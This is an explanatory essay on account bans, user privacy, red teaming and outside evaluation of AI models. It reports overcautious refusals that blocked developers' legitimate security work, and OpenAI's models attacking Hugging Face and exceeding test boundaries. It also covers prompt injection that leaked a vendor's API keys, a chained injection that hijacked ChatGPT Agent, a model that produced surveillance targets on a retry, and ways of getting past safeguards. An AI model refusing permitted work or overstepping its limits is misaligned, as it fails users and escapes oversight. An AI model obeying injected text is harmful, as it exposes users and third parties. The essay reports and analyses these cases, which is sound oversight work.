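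People without special access can find ordinary work blocked. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 stopped a developer from running checks on his own software. He continued with an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic confirmed that it had added a rule against copying games, but the cause of the reverse-engineering refusals is unknown.

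Verification also confirms only a person's identity. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bug bounties from companies they had also extorted, so a good record as a security researcher does not rule out misuse.

Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking attacker used prompt injection to make a vendor's automated testing system reveal its API keys, which let a program use a model and bill the keys' owner. The attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to one.

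### How well bans work

The effect of a ban depends on how long an account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If an attacker uses each account for d hours before losing it and needs r hours to get another, the share of time lost is

r / (r + d)

If accounts last three days and a replacement takes one hour, the attacker loses 1/73 of their time to bans, or about 1.4%. If identity checks increase the replacement time to a day, the share rises to 25%. If replacements still take an hour but the provider finds each account after an hour, it rises to 50%.

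Banning an account achieves little if the attacker has already abandoned it. In 2025, Russian-speaking hackers developing malware called ScopeCreep signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation and then often abandoned it, according to The Record's *OpenAI takes down ChatGPT accounts linked to state-backed hacking, disinformation*. Besides banning the accounts, OpenAI worked with the company hosting the malicious code to take it down, which probably did more damage to the operation.

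One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the person to try again, so it also built detectors for the methods this person used.

Stolen API keys cause a different problem, because the account belongs to a victim. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software found exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated between them, so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

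The provider should cancel a stolen key and warn its owner instead of banning them. This may only help briefly, because some criminals infect the owner's computer with malware that steals the replacement key too.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. Sharing information between companies is the best response, and it sometimes works. For example, a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to the Kenyan influence operation.

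It is hard to tell how much harm bans prevent. Anthropic says it stopped the French advertising agency's fake news network before the network could build a real audience. But most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little response, so the network might have failed without the ban.

### Models on a user's own machine

All of these responses depend on the provider controlling access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model themselves, and the developer can't monitor their conversations or cut off their access.

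The finished surveillance platform in Mali runs on local computers with local models, so Anthropic's ban ended only Claude's help with the engineering.

Honest users also have reasons to run their own models. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar cyber restrictions, suggested that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and alternative models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank, according to IBTimes UK. If strict monitoring drives away many users like him, providers will see less legitimate security work, and the monitoring probably won't reduce crime by attackers who have already left.

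A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, but not people who run the model themselves. Banks, email services and victims' security teams can also detect an attack, whichever model the attacker used, but they can't see the planning, which an AI provider is unusually well placed to find.

### The privacy of users' conversations

A provider has to monitor everyone to find a few attackers. People put private things into chatbots, including information about others who never agreed to it, such as the job candidates whose CVs a recruiter pasted into ChatGPT. Users have little way of checking what a provider looks for. A system that can identify covert propaganda could also identify legitimate political dissent if the company, or a government with power over it, changed the instructions.

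One reply is that software does most of the reading and people see only what it flags. This protects most users but is less reassuring for those whose exchanges are flagged. In the earlier example with two detectors, more than half of the exchanges that reached an analyst were harmless. Detectors with fewer false alarms therefore protect privacy as well as saving analysts work.

Anthropic's Clio protects privacy in another way, by showing analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of individual ones. This works for studying patterns of use. But before banning someone, an investigator will usually need to read what that person wrote, because a summary could leave out the detail that clears them.

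Deleting conversations quickly limits what a careless employee, a thief or a court order could expose, but it also removes evidence the provider may need later. A provider that deleted everything after a week could not reconstruct three weeks of attacks made with a stolen key, or check an appeal that arrived a month after a ban.

A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations early, keep flagged ones for longer, and record every time an employee opens one. Users would still have to trust the provider to follow its own rules, unless an outsider could inspect those records.

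### From an investigation to a new test

Investigators' findings can improve the safeguards. The Bangladeshi operation used a program to request the same batch from Claude each time, consisting of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic says it built detectors around the operation's "behavioral signatures", but doesn't say which features they use. If a detector checked only for those numbers, the operator could easily evade it by requesting 14 headlines. A detector for automated batches of invented news would be harder to evade, but might also flag a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation.

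One Chinese surveillance case revealed a weakness in Claude itself. Claude first refused a user's request to process a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. When the user tried again, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic says it is using these findings to develop new safeguards and train its models.

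A red team could turn the same case into a test by repeating the original request and the user's second attempt, then changing the country, language and official vocabulary. The test should also include harmless requests that look similar, such as a human rights group asking for a summary of the same report, to check that the repair hasn't made the model useless to the people the police were targeting. Some variants should stay out of the training data, because a model trained on all of them might pass the test and still help a police force that words its request differently.

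## Who does the testing, and what the law requires

Anthropic found the weakness in the Chinese surveillance case, chose how much to publish about it and is now fixing it. Unless someone else tests the fix, Anthropic will also decide whether it worked. This is normal, since much of the testing of AI models takes place inside the companies that develop them, according to Business Standard. Outsiders also test models, but their access, incentives and freedom to publish vary widely.

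| Tester | Usual access | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Everything, from training onwards | Find failures early, but also get the product released | The company decides |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Win the next contract | Often needs the company's consent |
| Government institute | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards, by agreement | Public safety, though it needs the company's cooperation | Publishes its own reports, without sensitive details |
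| Competition entrant | A chat window | Prizes and reputation | The organiser usually publishes the totals |
| Bug bounty hunter | The product, within the programme's rules | Payment for each valid report | Usually after the company has fixed the flaw |
| Uninvited researcher | An ordinary account | Publication, reputation or curiosity | Free to publish, but may lose the account |

Testers with better access generally have less freedom to publish. Government institutes come closest to having both. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, which let them take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. The attack worked about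 half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. But OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, so it could presumably end them.

A tester can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

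Outside reviewers do sometimes publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. But one critical review doesn't show how many others a company has held back. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company approves all the favourable ones and one of the critical ones. Even if every sentence in the seven published reviews is accurate, 86% of those reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all ten.

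### Why developers should not be the only testers

The argument for outside testing goes roughly like this:

1. A developer gains from results that make its model look safe.
2. Testers who depend on the developer tend to reach conclusions that suit it.
3. Outsiders find failures that the developer misses.
4. Other people bear much of the harm when a failure goes unnoticed.
5. So people who don't depend on the developer should test the model too.

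A developer that releases a dangerous product may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has good reasons to look for failures but much weaker reasons to publish them. Its incentives are therefore a stronger argument for having outsiders report the results than for having them carry out the attacks.

The best evidence that dependence distorts assessors' conclusions comes from financial auditing. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite research showing that financial dependence biases auditors towards findings that suit a company's management. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

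There is less evidence about AI. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, and no developer decided against releasing its model. That may have been reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems, but they gave so few details of the fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of harmful output, and the full cost wasn't disclosed for any of them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team's conflicting interests may keep it from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend this but can't enforce it.

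"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" warns that red teaming can become "security theater", a display of protection that mainly reassures people. It criticises companies and officials who treat red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. It still sees some value in red teaming, because each of the six exercises it examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The criticism fits some exercises better than others. The repeated rounds of attack and repair between AISI and OpenAI, for example, are hard to call theatre, because AISI's attacks kept succeeding and it said so publicly.

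CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is good evidence that outsiders find things developers miss. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many more examples from researchers who tested released products. Some got past safeguards by using less common languages, and others removed a model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. A company's safety team may also be too small or too similar in background to represent users worldwide.

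Testing can harm outside companies. During an OpenAI test in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Developers give three main reasons for limiting what outsiders can do.

One problem is that companies worry evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The concern is legitimate, but information that a company considers a trade secret may also be necessary for judging a model's risk. A reasonable solution is to let the company remove narrow categories of information and let the evaluator say publicly when the company has removed too much.

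Outside testing also carries security risks. Every extra organisation with an unprotected model is another place where something can go wrong, and criminals have already tried to reach restricted Claude models through outside evaluators. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. But the Hugging Face attack started in a test that OpenAI ran itself. These incidents are a reason to demand the same precautions of everyone who runs such tests, including the developer.

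The most difficult objection to answer is that outside testers lack expertise. A developer's employees know how they trained the model, while an outside tester may have only a few days to learn. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days there at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. More time would have helped with this. In fields such as biology, outside specialists may also know more than the company about how a crime or an accident would happen.

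The objections support limits on outside testing, but none justifies leaving all testing to the developer. Even OpenAI says, in a post about external testing, that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation".

### Researchers nobody invited

A company chooses its contractors and can refuse testing by a government institute. It has less control over a researcher who signs up as a customer and starts looking for flaws, but it can close the account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

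The threat of suspension can also affect researchers who never lose an account. Longpre and colleagues describe people who chose less dangerous subjects, delayed publication or told only a few friends what they had found. Some companies run researcher access programmes, but applicants who already know someone at the company seem to do better. These observations come from informal discussions among people who do such work, so they show the problem exists but not how common it is.

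"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies offer researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, a set of rules on how to test and when to report a flaw. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

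One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for people in advance, or that companies could at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude hobbyists without an institution. An appeal would help those hobbyists, but only after they had been suspended.

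Computer security had a similar conflict. Companies threatened and sued academics who reported flaws, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. The software industry now has established reporting channels, legal protections and bug bounties. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop wanted something similar for AI.

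Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence pointed out that flaws in AI are harder to pinpoint than flaws in ordinary software. A model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next ten times, and nobody may know why. A useful report of a flaw would therefore include the number of attempts as well as the prompt. It should probably go to several developers, because a jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on others.

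Companies have since created some ways for outsiders to get access, including bug bounties and the verified-access schemes for security researchers. These help the people who are admitted, but the company still chooses them. Longpre and colleagues gave this as their reason for calling access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent research.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Most earlier outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model, but embedded evaluators can examine how a company trains and monitors it.

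The two companies then had to negotiate the terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

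Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as still off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the removed text.

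Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiner. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites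 an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their work is narrower:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to staff who are not pre-approved |
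| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that this kind of work has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

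Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

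METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the September promises than anything OpenAI has agreed to. Neither company's programme does much yet to test safeguards against misuse by customers, because most of the work is about models that misbehave on their own. SecureBio's review is closer to the subject of customer misuse, but SecureBio can't publish it without approval.

### Binding duties in Europe

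Companies can drop embedded evaluators at any time, but the European Union requires some testing by law. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health or security, for example. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists two further duties, to report serious incidents and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers must inform the EU's AI Office of these incidents "without undue delay", according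 to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They must also notify the European Commission about such models, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Article 55 sets few requirements for how thoroughly a provider must test. Providers must follow standardised evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art, and their testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks. The article sets no minimum number of hours or attempts and no maximum attack success rate. A provider would have a weak argument that a list of old jailbreaks satisfies the duty, now that Nasr and colleagues have shown how misleading the results from such lists can be. The phrase "state of the art" should make the duty stricter as methods improve, if the AI Office enforces it that way.

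The EU also has a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Koivula and Tlaie report that the code specifies situations in which a provider needs an independent assessment. It therefore goes further than Article 55 on who should do the testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to providers whether or not they sign.

### State law and federal promises in the United States

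In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on the developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, the state enacted SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It lets them decide which attacks to try and how much testing to do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

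A developer can also be sued over its testing under much older and more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims are based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

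The allegations are unproven, but if the state wins, developers will have a legal reason to contain their tests, even where no statute specifies how. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, so a company's voluntary promises about testing could be used as evidence against it.

Most federal arrangements for AI testing are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord signalled that the government did not plan to regulate for now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its four November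 agreements, so the promise has had some effect. But an outside evaluator with six weeks and a short list of approved contacts could count towards the promise as much as METR's six people at Anthropic.

Guidance from NIST, including its catalogue of attacks, is voluntary as well.

Some companies have asked for stricter rules. According to CSO Online (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the federal government evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to decide whether a company may release them. OpenAI has also supported two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Under the federal proposal, the developer would no longer be the only one to test its model, but it would still decide whether to release the model after testers have found something wrong, which is the decision that worries Feffer and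 colleagues.

It would probably be better for the law to require disclosure than a fixed number of testing hours. A fixed number would soon be out of date, and it would encourage companies to spend those hours on easy attacks. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams could serve as a starting point. The questions cover which version of the model the team tested, what level of risk it would accept, who took part, how much time and computing power it had, and who is responsible for fixing the problems it found. Most of the answers would be of little use to an attacker, and they would show outsiders how much effort lies behind a claim that testers found nothing.
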